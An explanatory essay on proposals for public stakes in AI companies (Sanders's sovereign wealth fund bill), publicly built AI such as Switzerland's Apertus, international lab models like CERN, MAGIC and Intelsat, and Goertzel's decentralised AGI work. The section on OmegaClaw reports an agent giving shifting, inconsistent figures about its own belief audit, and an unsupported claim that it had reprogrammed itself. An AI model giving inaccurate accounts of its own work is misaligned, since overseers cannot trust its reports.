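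One clause could frustrate the senator's own purpose by barring the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that has the effect of coordinating how they compete. If the commission tried to slow several labs at once, they could argue that it was violating this ban. If it tried to slow them one at a time, each lab would fear losing ground to the others. American Action Forum raises the opposite objection, that nobody could enforce the ban because the state's directors would pursue the same goals at every company.

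### The state as owner

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's goals but think that government ownership of shares in AI companies would defeat them. (Nathan Sanders, who wrote the article with security expert Bruce Schneier, is not the senator.) If a government owned part of Nvidia, it would profit when the company sold more chips, so it would have a reason to weaken regulation, hold back competitors and encourage people to use AI whether or not it suits the task. They point to Norway, whose fund has large stakes in oil companies. In their view, the fund has not made those companies greener, and the government's dependence on them has discouraged it from acting on climate change.

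The bill partly protects against this. Financial solvency is only one of the commission's five official goals, and the fund is not allowed to bail out AI companies. But Congress would decide how to regulate the companies, and its members would not want to tell voters that a new safety rule had reduced their cheques.

Governments also protect important companies that they don't own. In November, Nvidia's board dismissed Jensen Huang over alleged misconduct and then reinstated him, allegedly under intense White House lobbying, although the federal government had no stake in the company. The case also partly supports the objection, since Trump made up to $15 million on his own Nvidia shares on the day of the reinstatement, according to Common Dreams.

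Sanders and Schneier would rather share the gains through taxes, such as one on data centres' energy use, and influence the technology through a public option, meaning AI that public institutions build and run. The energy tax would have a milder form of the same problem, because the government would collect more as data centres used more energy. But it would raise cash, even from companies that make no profit.

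Another worry is that the state would have too much power. Goertzel wants no single company or state to control AGI, and one commission with half the votes at every large American lab would come close to such control. Reason notes that authoritarian governments have used sovereign wealth funds to pay for wars and repression, though it considers such extreme abuse unlikely in the United States. American Action Forum expects more ordinary favouritism, with companies winning contracts through White House connections rather than the quality of their products.

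Supporters can answer that power over AI is already concentrated in companies whose founders nobody elected, and that the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. Its independence is less certain. Sanders's office promises a bipartisan list of candidates from Congress, but under the bill the lists come from the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, who usually both represent the majority party in their chambers. A president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump has already dismissed members of other federal commissions with similar protection.

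### The comparison with Norway

Norway's fund is a poor precedent for a 50% stake because its rules limit it to 10% of the voting shares in any one company. It also invests abroad, across thousands of companies, which protects Norwegians from a collapse in a single industry. Sanders's fund would hold shares only in American AI companies, so an AI crash could cut its payments just as people in the industry were losing their jobs. Norway aims to spend about 3% of its fund each year, while Sanders's bill would spend 5%.

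Defenders of the bill could reply that its critics compare it with the wrong part of Norway's system. Norway's fund holds savings that come largely from heavy taxes on oil companies and from direct state ownership, including about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor. Norway therefore takes a large part of its oil industry's gains and spreads the risk by investing them elsewhere, whereas Sanders's fund would leave the gains it takes in the same industry.

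Unlike Norway's oil, AI companies can also move abroad. One analyst quoted by The Center Square called the Sanders bill "nutty", and others warned that it would drive companies offshore. To discourage this, the bill would keep taxing a company that moves abroad if its former shareholders still own most of it, or if its managers and a good part of its business remain in the United States. That should deter existing labs from leaving, but it would do little to stop founders from starting their next company in another country. It may also be hard to persuade investors to fund a company that will lose half of its equity when it succeeds.

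### People outside the United States

The bill bases the public's claim on the idea that AI gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, code and conversations. That reasoning applies to a novelist in Lagos as much as to one in Vermont, but the payments would go only to the American people. OpenAI's proposed fund has the same limit, although the company's mission is to benefit all of humanity.

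Dividing $350 billion a year among everyone on Earth would give each person about $43 a year. That would make little difference in Norway and a good deal more in the poorest countries, so a global dividend would arguably do more good per dollar than an American one. Congress could pay for it but is very unlikely to, because its members answer to American voters.

Other governments could tax AI companies' sales in their own countries or buy shares. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports that Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have begun to plan AI-focused funds. Countries with little money to invest and few paying customers for AI have neither option. A Windfall Clause could help them because a company can choose recipients anywhere. Anthropic's fund could help them too, but both depend on the company's goodwill.

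### Where the proposals stand

In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans said AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to a public fund, Schena reports. Politicians are more divided. Soon after Senator Sanders announced his plan, Altman asked to meet him. Altman told Sanders he agreed that the public should have equity in AI companies but couldn't support a 50% stake.

Trump likes the general idea. In June he described "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that there was no legal mechanism for doing this at the time. His officials disagree about the form. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use the equity to fund Trump Accounts, the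 government's investment accounts for children. Trump ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) noted 16 months later that the government had not set one up.

Instead, his administration has bought stakes in companies one at a time. By the start of December it had stakes in 41, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and Trump was reportedly considering one in Nvidia. He had told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. A Cato analyst objected that the government is supposed to be neutral between companies but now owns part of some of them.

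Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it becomes law first. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. He plans to reintroduce a different bill next year to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*.

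The American public owns shares in some technology companies through the government, but individual Americans have no claim on the proceeds. Schena explains that income from the government's existing stakes returns to the government with no set purpose, and that no current rule would direct income from AI shares to people who lose work because of AI.

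## AI built and run by public institutions

A government could build and run AI itself, an approach known as public AI. If it instead owned shares in an AI company, it could vote on what the company does but would still depend on the company to build the AI. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* credits Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders with coining the term "public AI" and likens the approach to highways, libraries and the BBC.

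### The AI public option

Schneier and Sanders want national or state governments to pay for AI models, and public institutions to develop and operate them under democratic control. Private companies could still sell their own. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) suggests that the public models use properly licensed training data and renewable energy, and that people get them at cost, like water or power. *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) criticizes companies for making decisions about their models in secret, and calls for public models to be fully open. *Policy 101* (Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir) recommends political oversight and public participation, and says governments should hire and train enough experts of their own to depend less on contractors.

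The term "public option" comes from the American debate about health insurance, where it means a government plan that competes with private ones. Sanders and Schneier describe a public model as a "competitive baseline" that private products must match or exceed to win business. Suppose a city pays a company $100,000 a year to translate its documents, and a public model could handle the routine four-fifths of them for $30,000. The city could then move most of its work, so the company would have to lower its price or offer something the public model lacks. A public model can create this pressure without being the best, as long as it does some tasks well enough that customers can credibly threaten to leave. It puts no pressure on the company for tasks that only a frontier model can do.

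Free models already exert much of this pressure on prices. Schneier and Sanders (2026) themselves note in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that open-source and Chinese developers give away models only a few months behind the leaders. A public model could add more pressure on how companies behave. If a lab claims it can't disclose its training data or respect website owners' wishes, a public model that does both shows that it's possible and roughly how much performance is lost.

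Schneier and Sanders propose a public option that differs from the labs in its goal as well as its ownership. They want public AI to be as useful as possible to society, and they call the pursuit of AGI fanciful and antisocial. But their plan doesn't stop anyone else from pursuing AGI, so someone who expects a private lab to build it soon would still need a plan for that lab.

In August 2026 they proposed such a plan, but only for a market crash. If investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, they want the US government to take over both companies and split each in two. National laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models, and regulated local or regional utilities would run the computers. Three months later, Anthropic raised more money on the stock market than any company before it, so the plan's condition has not been met.

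### How Switzerland built Apertus

Sanders and Schneier's main example is Apertus, a language model that Switzerland released in September 2025. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS provides more than 10 million hours of chip time, and the board that oversees the federal universities provides money.

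One motive is independence. Antoine Bosselut, one of the project's leaders, argued in Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* that the developers of ChatGPT or Claude could cut Switzerland off overnight. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* cites a precedent from June, when Anthropic blocked Claude because of American export controls. Sanders and Schneier warn that "sovereign AI" is often a sales pitch from big technology companies, and that it can cost the public money without giving the public control. Apertus is a better case than most because public employees built it.

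*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Both learned from 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The team trained the larger one on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips in Alps, the centre's supercomputer. At that scale, the chips together processed nearly 3 million tokens a second, fast enough to finish in about 59 days without interruptions. Allowing for failures and restarts, the team estimates that a realistic run would take about 90 days. Training used roughly 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity from hydropower.

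The final run used about 6 million chip-hours, and experiments may have brought the total to 10 million. Sanders and Schneier estimate that this computing would cost $36 million to $100 million at commercial rates of $6 to $10 per chip-hour. About 20 researchers worked substantially on the model for six months, and about 80 others contributed.

### Data rules and openness

Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages not to copy. Most developers who respect these files check them only when they collect the data. The Apertus team applied the files as they stood in January 2025 to older data as well, deleting pages collected as early as 2013 if the owner had since barred AI companies. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The team also replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and in nine languages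 discarded the 5% of documents that looked most toxic.

In the Guardian, Sanders and Schneier described Apertus's training data as "appropriately licensed", which is too generous. The team treats a site's text as usable unless the site opts out, so text from a site with no robots.txt file counts as usable. In their longer article on Apertus, they acknowledge that the project doesn't seem ready to pay anyone whose work it uses, while private labs have started to buy licences for some of the work they use.

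To keep the model from reciting its sources, the team excluded about one token in fifty from what it learned to predict. When the model starts to reproduce a passage, it reaches a token it never learned to predict there and diverges from the text. The 50 tokens before a given token determine whether it is excluded, so the same passage has the same gaps every time it appears. The team tested this by adding excerpts from old books to the training data up to 128 times each, and the model reproduced them no more closely than books that weren't in the data. The method failed on famous texts such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, because they exist online in many slightly different layouts and a single changed line break moves the gaps.

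Developers of most "open" models release only the weights, but the Apertus team also publishes the training code, the methods for rebuilding the dataset and intermediate versions of the model, under a licence that allows commercial use. Outsiders can therefore check claims that they would have to take on trust from OpenAI. Openness doesn't guarantee clear explanations, though. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside assessment of the team's published training-data summary for the next version, gave the general information section only 48 out of 100 for clarity.

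The model's values are also public, in a charter of eleven principles. After writing the charter, the team surveyed about 140 Swiss residents. On average, 97% of those with an opinion on a principle agreed with it, but the sample was small and few people would object to principles such as preventing harm. To train the model to follow the charter on controversial subjects, the team had its answers scored by Qwen3-32B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The use of Qwen and American chips shows that a "sovereign" model can still depend heavily on foreign companies.

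### Test results

The table compares the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus with OLMo 2, a fully open model from an American nonprofit, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. The scores, in percent, are from Hernández-Cano and colleagues.

| Test | What it measures | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
| Hendrycks MATH | Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 |
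| HumanEval | Writing code, ten attempts | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 75.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 |
| INCLUDE | Regional knowledge in 44 languages | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 |

Apertus was well behind Llama on every test, and Llama was far from the frontier. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Its data rules only partly explain the gap. The team had not yet used the extra reinforcement learning that improves most rivals' mathematics and coding. OLMo, whose data is also public, did better than Apertus on three of the five tests with fewer than half as many parameters.

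Languages are the model's strength. Its training data covers 1,811 of them, although it learned to hold conversations in far fewer. The first version translated Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages, better than Llama did. Bilingual judges scored the next version's translations from German into one Romansh dialect at 77.1 out of 100, up from 51.8 for the first, the Swiss news site Persönlich reports in *Lia Rumantscha*. A public developer adds the most in languages like this, because companies have little commercial reason to serve so few speakers.

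### Who uses it and what comes next

Apertus had passed 2.7 million downloads by May 2026, according to Schlag (2026), in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, and Swissinfo put the figure at six million in November. Downloads say little about use, because one person can download a model many times and never run it. The project's community manager knew of at least 70 outside deployments after a year, he told Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

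The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate government documents, including those from its migration office, without sending them to a commercial provider. CSCS (2026) also mentions a Basel news site that uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves. Singapore's public AI programme, which had started to build on models from Google and Alibaba, has based one version of its SEA-LION model on Apertus because it wanted to know exactly what was in the training data. The Zurich agency Liip, however, tested Apertus for a service that answers residents' questions and has not used it for clients, because the model's answers strayed too often from the sources it was given.

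The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that the team continued training the old model instead of starting again, adding images and audio, then better data, then much longer documents. The larger model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). It can now reason before it answers, but Artificialy still finds it weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks.

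Apertus 2.0 is already in training. In May, Imanol Schlag, another of the project's leaders, said it would come out in 2026 and be up to ten times larger for the same running cost. Blick now expects it in the first quarter of 2027. It will be the largest model the team can train on its own machine, Alps. A model needing ten times the chip-hours of Apertus's final run would occupy all of Alps for nearly eight months, and other scientists need the machine too.

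Schlag says that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models". That is realistic, but it limits how much pressure Apertus can put on the companies that make them. Ticino has an alternative to a commercial translator, but a company that wants an AI agent to write its software doesn't yet have a Swiss alternative to Claude.

Apertus is not fully under democratic control either. Sanders and Schneier found that its scientists prefer to keep politicians out of their decisions, so the public has less say over Apertus than over the electricity supply.

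### Public computing programmes

Most governments spend their AI money on computers for others to use rather than on building their own models. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. In January 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later, largely with computing power from existing federal machines and donations from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 it offered up to $35 million for an organisation to run a permanent version. In *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation* (Inside AI Policy, 2023), Schneier called the resource "a start" towards a public option. It is a modest start, because universities that use it still depend on companies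 such as Nvidia for chips and Microsoft for credits.

CalCompute is California's planned public computing cluster. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, creates a consortium to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The consortium's work depends on the legislature funding it, and the law sets no budget for the cluster.

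The European Union's AI gigafactories are much bigger. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four of them, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest, and in January 2026 EU governments approved the legal change needed to build them. The sites will be public-private partnerships, and their users will include private developers. They could therefore help a European company join the race to build AGI as easily as they could help a public institution build an alternative.

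Schneier and Sanders object that Canada's C$2 billion computing strategy treats public money mainly as a way to attract private capital. Their objection applies to all these programmes. Public computers are necessary for public AI, as Alps was for Apertus, but someone must also decide that the public will own what those computers produce.

### A CERN for AI

Only the United States and China seem able to pay for frontier AI alone, so some people want countries to share the cost. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states pay according to the size of their economies, but each has one vote on its governing council. Its founding treaty forbids military work and requires it to publish its results.

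People use "CERN for AI" to describe different projects. In the narrowest version, governments would fund a joint laboratory to study safety while leaving frontier development to the companies. The laboratory would need access to the companies' best models, and the companies might refuse. A nonprofit such as LawZero can do some of the same research, but governments could require access by law.

A more ambitious version would build powerful models itself, alongside the private labs. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed one for Europe and its partners in January 2025 and estimated that it would cost €30 to €35 billion over the first three years. The European Commission compared its gigafactories to a CERN for AI, although they would be separate sites with private partners.

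CERN differs from a public AI lab in ways that weaken the analogy. No company wanted to build a particle collider, so CERN never had to compete with one for staff or customers, and its discoveries had no immediate commercial or military value. Countries also accept equal votes more easily when none of them expects to gain power from the results. The United States is very unlikely to put its most valuable technology under a council where it has the same vote as a much smaller country such as Slovenia.

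### MAGIC

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would replace all private frontier AI work. Member states would jointly support this one secure, safety-focused institution, share its benefits, and ban advanced AI development everywhere else. Companies could still make narrow AI, such as systems that read medical scans.

This is the only one of the three plans that would end the race among its members, because none of them would have a rival lab at home. It would also concentrate the technology in one place, so a mistake or a takeover there would be worse than at any single company today. Governments would presumably hold the votes, but the founders would have to choose whether each country gets one vote or votes are weighted by money or computing power. The proposal expressly leaves aside whether the ban is politically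 feasible, which is the hardest part because the ban has to cover China and the United States to be of much use.

### The Intelsat model

The United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat in 1964 as an international organisation to build and own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that Intelsat is a better model for AGI than CERN because satellites, like AGI, were valuable commercially and strategically. Forethought believes the United States and its allies gained more from Intelsat than the United States would have gained alone.

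Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment, which later depended on how much they used the system. The American member held about 61% of the votes at first, but the permanent agreement of the 1970s capped each member's share at 40%. If eleven members had held equal votes, the United States would have had 9%. Weighted votes give the leading country a reason to join, and capping its share helps persuade the others to stay.

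An Intelsat for AGI would bring private companies into a joint project instead of abolishing them. Intelsat's American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, and private manufacturers built the satellites. An AI lab could fill either role. Any separate international systems that members used could not do Intelsat significant economic harm, which was a softer restriction than MAGIC's ban. The restriction didn't last, since the United States allowed private competitors in the 1980s. The Soviet Union set up a rival organisation and stayed out of Intelsat until 1991, and China might do the same with AI.

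### What public money could buy

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, or nearly $2 billion a day, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The table shows how long the four companies would take to spend each public project's whole budget at that rate, with euros converted at $1.15. Current AI is an organisation founded at the 2025 Paris AI summit to build a public alternative to private AI, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*.

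| Project | Budget | Time for the four companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0, computing only | $36–100 million | 26 to 72 minutes |
| Current AI | $2.5 billion over five years | 30 hours |
| NAIRR, as the task force proposed | $2.6 billion over six years | 31 hours |
| EU gigafactories | €20 billion | 12 days |
| CERN for AI, European proposal | €30–35 billion over three years | 17 to 20 days |
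| All US federal research and development | $200 billion a year | 101 days |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The companies spend much of this money on data centres that serve customers, and a public project that only trained a model would not need most of them. But the United States could not match the companies' spending even if it gave AI its entire research budget, which also pays for medicine, space and defence research.

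For around $100 million a year, a country could regularly train a model like Apertus, run it for schools and government offices, and cover languages that companies neglect. The work would also train engineers who could test private models for the government, which would cost far less than building a rival. For several billion dollars, the country could build one gigafactory with about as many chips as OpenAI used for Astra. If a single public team had sole use of the site, it might train a model about the size of Astra. The team would still be behind, because OpenAI was already due to get several times as many chips, and it couldn't afford to give hundreds of millions of people free access.

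Only a project on the scale of MAGIC or Intelsat could realistically lead, mainly by taking over the labs' computers and staff. Its members would then redirect money already in the industry instead of trying to match it.

### Objections and replies

The cost objection is more serious than the price of one training run suggests. Schneier and Sanders argue that private labs will struggle to profit because each frontier model loses its value within months. A public lab at the frontier would face the same problem, and taxpayers would have to pay for each new model. Schneier and Sanders reply that a public lab can move more slowly, since it doesn't need to impress investors, and can weigh each training run against its benefit to the public. This answers the objection only if the public lab isn't meant to lead.

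Low pay makes it hard for public labs to recruit. Schneier and Sanders would pay the staff of nationalised labs like civil servants and let anyone who objects leave. Many would leave as long as other companies paid much more. Apertus shows that a public team can attract capable people who want to do open research, but Schlag told Schneier and Sanders that much of the work of maintaining a model for civic use doesn't lead to publications or promotion. Switzerland has set up a cooperative to take on some of that work.

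Political control worries people who distrust their government more than they distrust OpenAI. A US federal AI agency would answer to a president whose Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing its terms, and a future government could make a public chatbot flatter it. Advocates can point to the BBC, which has public funding and editorial independence. Making the model open also helps, because outsiders can inspect its training for slant or retrain it. But making a public lab more independent of politicians weakens the claim that voters control it. The Apertus project chose independence, while Sanders and Schneier would prefer more accountability.

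The precedents that advocates of public AI favour make military control a real concern. Schneier and colleagues cite ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which the US defence department paid for. The national laboratories that developed nuclear power also developed nuclear weapons. A treaty like CERN's could rule out military work, but governments would be much more tempted to break it for AGI than for particle physics. Private ownership offers little protection either, since OpenAI and Google already supply the Pentagon, and any army can download an open model such as Apertus.

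Finally, a public lab might add another competitor to a race that already has too many. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team usually raises the risk of disaster. Apertus does not pose that danger at present, since its training took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, two-thirds of the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Schneier and Sanders also expect public ownership to replace the labs' competing training runs with scientific cooperation. Nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic together would merge two competitors into one. But a European frontier lab would be a new competitor, and its governments would have the same reason as every other entrant not to slow down first.

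## Open and decentralised AGI

Ben Goertzel doesn't want AGI to have an owner, and a public lab would still have one. His BGI movement would write the software in the open, run it on computers owned by many people, build concern for others into its goals and let people around the world help govern it. He wants to do this quickly, before a company or a government builds AGI for its own ends.

The programme rests on two separate criticisms of the frontier labs. Goertzel argues that they have the wrong architecture, because language models won't become AGI just by getting bigger, and that they have the wrong owners. If he is right only about architecture, a company such as Google could download his open-source code and build its own AGI with it. The sensible project would be an open language model, such as Switzerland's Apertus, if he is right only about ownership.

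### What language models lack

The most recent full statement of both criticisms is Goertzel's *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a May 2026 appeal for staff and investors. He wants a system with lasting memory that can inspect its own reasoning and divide its effort among several goals. He thought human-level AGI could arrive within 12 to 18 months, though it might take three or four years. Seven months earlier he had given a range of 2 to 15 years, according to Mindplex.

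In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel explained the technical problem to Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about the danger of AI. A lab trains a model, freezes it and sells access to it, whereas a brain keeps learning as it works. A developer can't simply keep training the model on the new data it receives, because new learning tends to overwrite old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Goertzel also thinks language models are poor at checking ideas against reality and mostly recombine what people have written. He would still use one as a source of knowledge inside a larger system.

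The labs have partly accepted this in practice. Goertzel told Shapira that a leak of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had revealed about 600,000 lines of software around the language model. He takes this as proof that scale alone isn't enough, but it also suggests that a lab can add the missing parts to a language model without adopting a new architecture.

### How Hyperon would answer a question

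Goertzel's alternative is Hyperon, an open-source framework that succeeds his earlier OpenCog system. Its central part is the Atomspace, a store of knowledge that *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes as a metagraph. Each link in an ordinary graph joins two points, but a link in a metagraph can join any number of things, including other links. The Atomspace can therefore record, for example, both that parcel 17 comes from Norway and that Carla said so.

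Suppose someone asks whether parcel 17 will be late. (The example and its figures are invented.) A language model first translates the question into logical notation, a use that Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes for text of any kind. A short program then searches the Atomspace with a pattern such as

(from parcel-17 $country)

in which the last word is a blank. The search fills the blank with "Norway". The program is in MeTTa, a language that *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) defines formally. MeTTa programs are themselves pieces of the Atomspace, so one program can read and rewrite another.

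The system must next decide which facts to use. Even 1,000 facts make nearly a million ordered pairs that it could try to combine. Hyperon narrows the search with Economic Attention Networks, which give each item some amount of a kind of currency. When a question mentions parcel 17, the system assigns currency to that item, and the currency spreads along the links to Norway, customs and delays. The system then works on the items with the most currency and ignores others, such as Carla's birthday.

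Probabilistic Logic Networks then do the reasoning. Each fact has a strength, which is roughly a probability, and a confidence that grows with the evidence for it. Suppose 90% of parcels from Norway go through customs, and 40% of the parcels that go through customs are late. Customs handles 20% of all parcels, and 12% of all parcels are late. Those that skip customs must then be late 5% of the time, since (0.12 − 0.20 × 0.40) / 0.80 = 0.05. For a parcel from Norway, the chance of a delay is

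0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.365

or 36.5%. This assumes that customs delays Norwegian parcels as often as any others. The language model puts the answer into English, and the Atomspace keeps it along with the steps that led to it. If the parcel comes on time, the system can revise its figures without retraining the language model.

A chatbot with a database and a calculator could also answer this question. A commenter on Goertzel's post pointed out that Claude Code already does something similar by writing a program, running it and correcting it. Hyperon is supposed to do better on much larger problems, where logic, neural networks and evolutionary learning (which varies programs and keeps the best) share one memory. But if the language model mistranslates the question in the first step, Hyperon will give a precise answer to a different question.

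Goertzel's team is also working on training language models with predictive coding instead of backpropagation, the method developers use today. Backpropagation measures the error in a network's output and sends corrections back through every layer. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. Goertzel hopes this will let a model keep learning while people use it, but he acknowledges that nobody has yet scaled the method up.

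### What the team has measured

OmegaClaw is the first product of this work that an ordinary person can talk to. It is an agent that runs on standard language models and uses the Atomspace as part of its memory. Its control loop is only about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a developers' guide. Goertzel finds that it has a better memory and a stronger sense of itself than comparable agents, but he told Shapira that this doesn't necessarily show up on benchmarks. He added that ChatGPT wasn't the best on any benchmark when it came out either, but the same is true of many bad products.

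The most detailed evidence is a conversation Goertzel describes in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*. He gave an OmegaClaw agent called Max a mathematical paper on honesty, which he had produced quickly with several language models. The paper assumed that an agent can detect its own dishonest beliefs. Max objected that beliefs held in separate contexts can contradict each other without the agent noticing, and cited an earlier audit of its own beliefs. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem. It shows that total dishonesty stays bounded if audits run on a schedule, whether or not the agent suspects a contradiction, and expose a large enough share of the hidden ones.

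The objection was a good one, but the agent's account of the evidence changed during the conversation. It first wrote that five of its seven beliefs had been inflated and that a colleague had exposed them. Later it wrote that the colleague had caught two of the seven, and gave the share exposed as 0.286. If five beliefs were inflated and he caught two, the share of inflated beliefs he exposed was 0.4. Goertzel quotes both versions without noting the difference. He also claims in his subtitle that the agent reprogrammed itself, but the agent wrote in its last message on the subject that the new audits were not yet running. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Hyperon's memory makes an agent more reliable.

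In August 2026, Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* proposed that agents add one mechanism at a time to OmegaClaw and keep it only if it helps. Goertzel acknowledges that when he and his colleagues began planning this, they found they didn't yet have a set of tasks to measure whether a mechanism helps.

They have since sketched a sensible test plan. It includes mazes, simulated laboratories and mathematical proofs, with specialised programs as a baseline. If an agent gets lost in a maze, for example, the testers would give it a perfect map to find out why. If it then finds its way, the fault was in its map rather than its planning. The testers would separate the effects of two mechanisms by comparing the system with neither, with each alone and with both.

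Such tests could also answer the objection that Hyperon's supporters can blame any failure on the parts they haven't added yet. Goertzel expects some abilities to appear only when many parts work together, but he accepts that each useful part should improve at least some scores by itself. If several parts don't, that will be evidence against the architecture. For OmegaClaw, the most informative comparison would be with the same language model attached to an ordinary memory store.

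### Whether returns to scaling have flattened

In May, Goertzel wrote that ten times as much training compute now gives only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks. He called this a measurable flattening over the last two generations of models, but cited no data for it.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show flattening by themselves. If every tenfold increase in compute doubles performance, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute give 2, 4 and 8 times the performance. That trend is steady, though it requires a lot of compute. Flattening would mean that each tenfold increase multiplies performance by less than the last one did. The meaning of "twofold" is also unclear on a test scored out of 100, where a model that gets 60% can't double its score but can halve its errors.

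Overall progress hasn't flattened. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score was about 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. The latest gain works out to about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend since 2024. On ARC-AGI-3, the best model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. On the standard setup, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra nearly 63% in September. Goertzel wrote his post before either model came out.

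None of this shows that scaling caused the gains. Epoch plots ability against time, and over that time the labs also changed their data, used more reinforcement learning (training on tasks with a reward for success) and let models reason for longer. Isolating the effect of scaling would require training several models by the same method with different amounts of compute. The labs rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to make this comparison using released models.

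Astra's second ARC-AGI-3 score, 99.9%, gives some support to Goertzel's view that memory matters and that the labs get it from outside the model. The extra 37 points came from better memory around the model, with no additional training. But an ordinary language model with fairly simple additions did extremely well on a test that every model had failed six months earlier. Goertzel may be right that scaling alone won't produce AGI, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't support his claim that the labs' approach is stalling.

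Events so far have not supported his commercial argument either. He wrote that the labs' need for capital was forcing them into financial structures that were increasingly hard to sustain. Six months later, Anthropic raised a record sum on the stock market.

### The network, the token and OpenBGI

Goertzel's argument about ownership doesn't depend on whether Hyperon works. He thinks that if a single faction can capture AGI, one almost certainly will. He cites OpenAI's change of structure and concludes that no founder's promise reliably survives enough financial pressure. He objects to state control for similar reasons. He also argues that buyers should prefer a system that they can inspect and that no owner can redirect, because a hospital or government that builds on somebody else's AGI has to worry that a new owner will change it.

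Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017 to provide the infrastructure. It issued a token, a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep so that none can alter it alone. In 2024 SingularityNET and two other projects formed the ASI Alliance and merged their tokens into the ASI token. The alliance is building its own blockchain, which will run programs written in MeTTa. Goertzel told Shapira that he expected it to launch around the end of 2026.

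The token is meant to pay for work on the network. In Goertzel's example, a customer pays $500 a month for a research assistant. The system converts the money into tokens, which the assistant spends on computing and on help from other agents. SingularityNET also kept a reserve of tokens from its first sale, which it can use to pay developers. The plan depends on the service having enough customers. Otherwise, the token's price rests mainly on the hope of future customers. Goertzel admitted that "hype goes faster than technology" when Shapira noted that the alliance already had a token called ASI.

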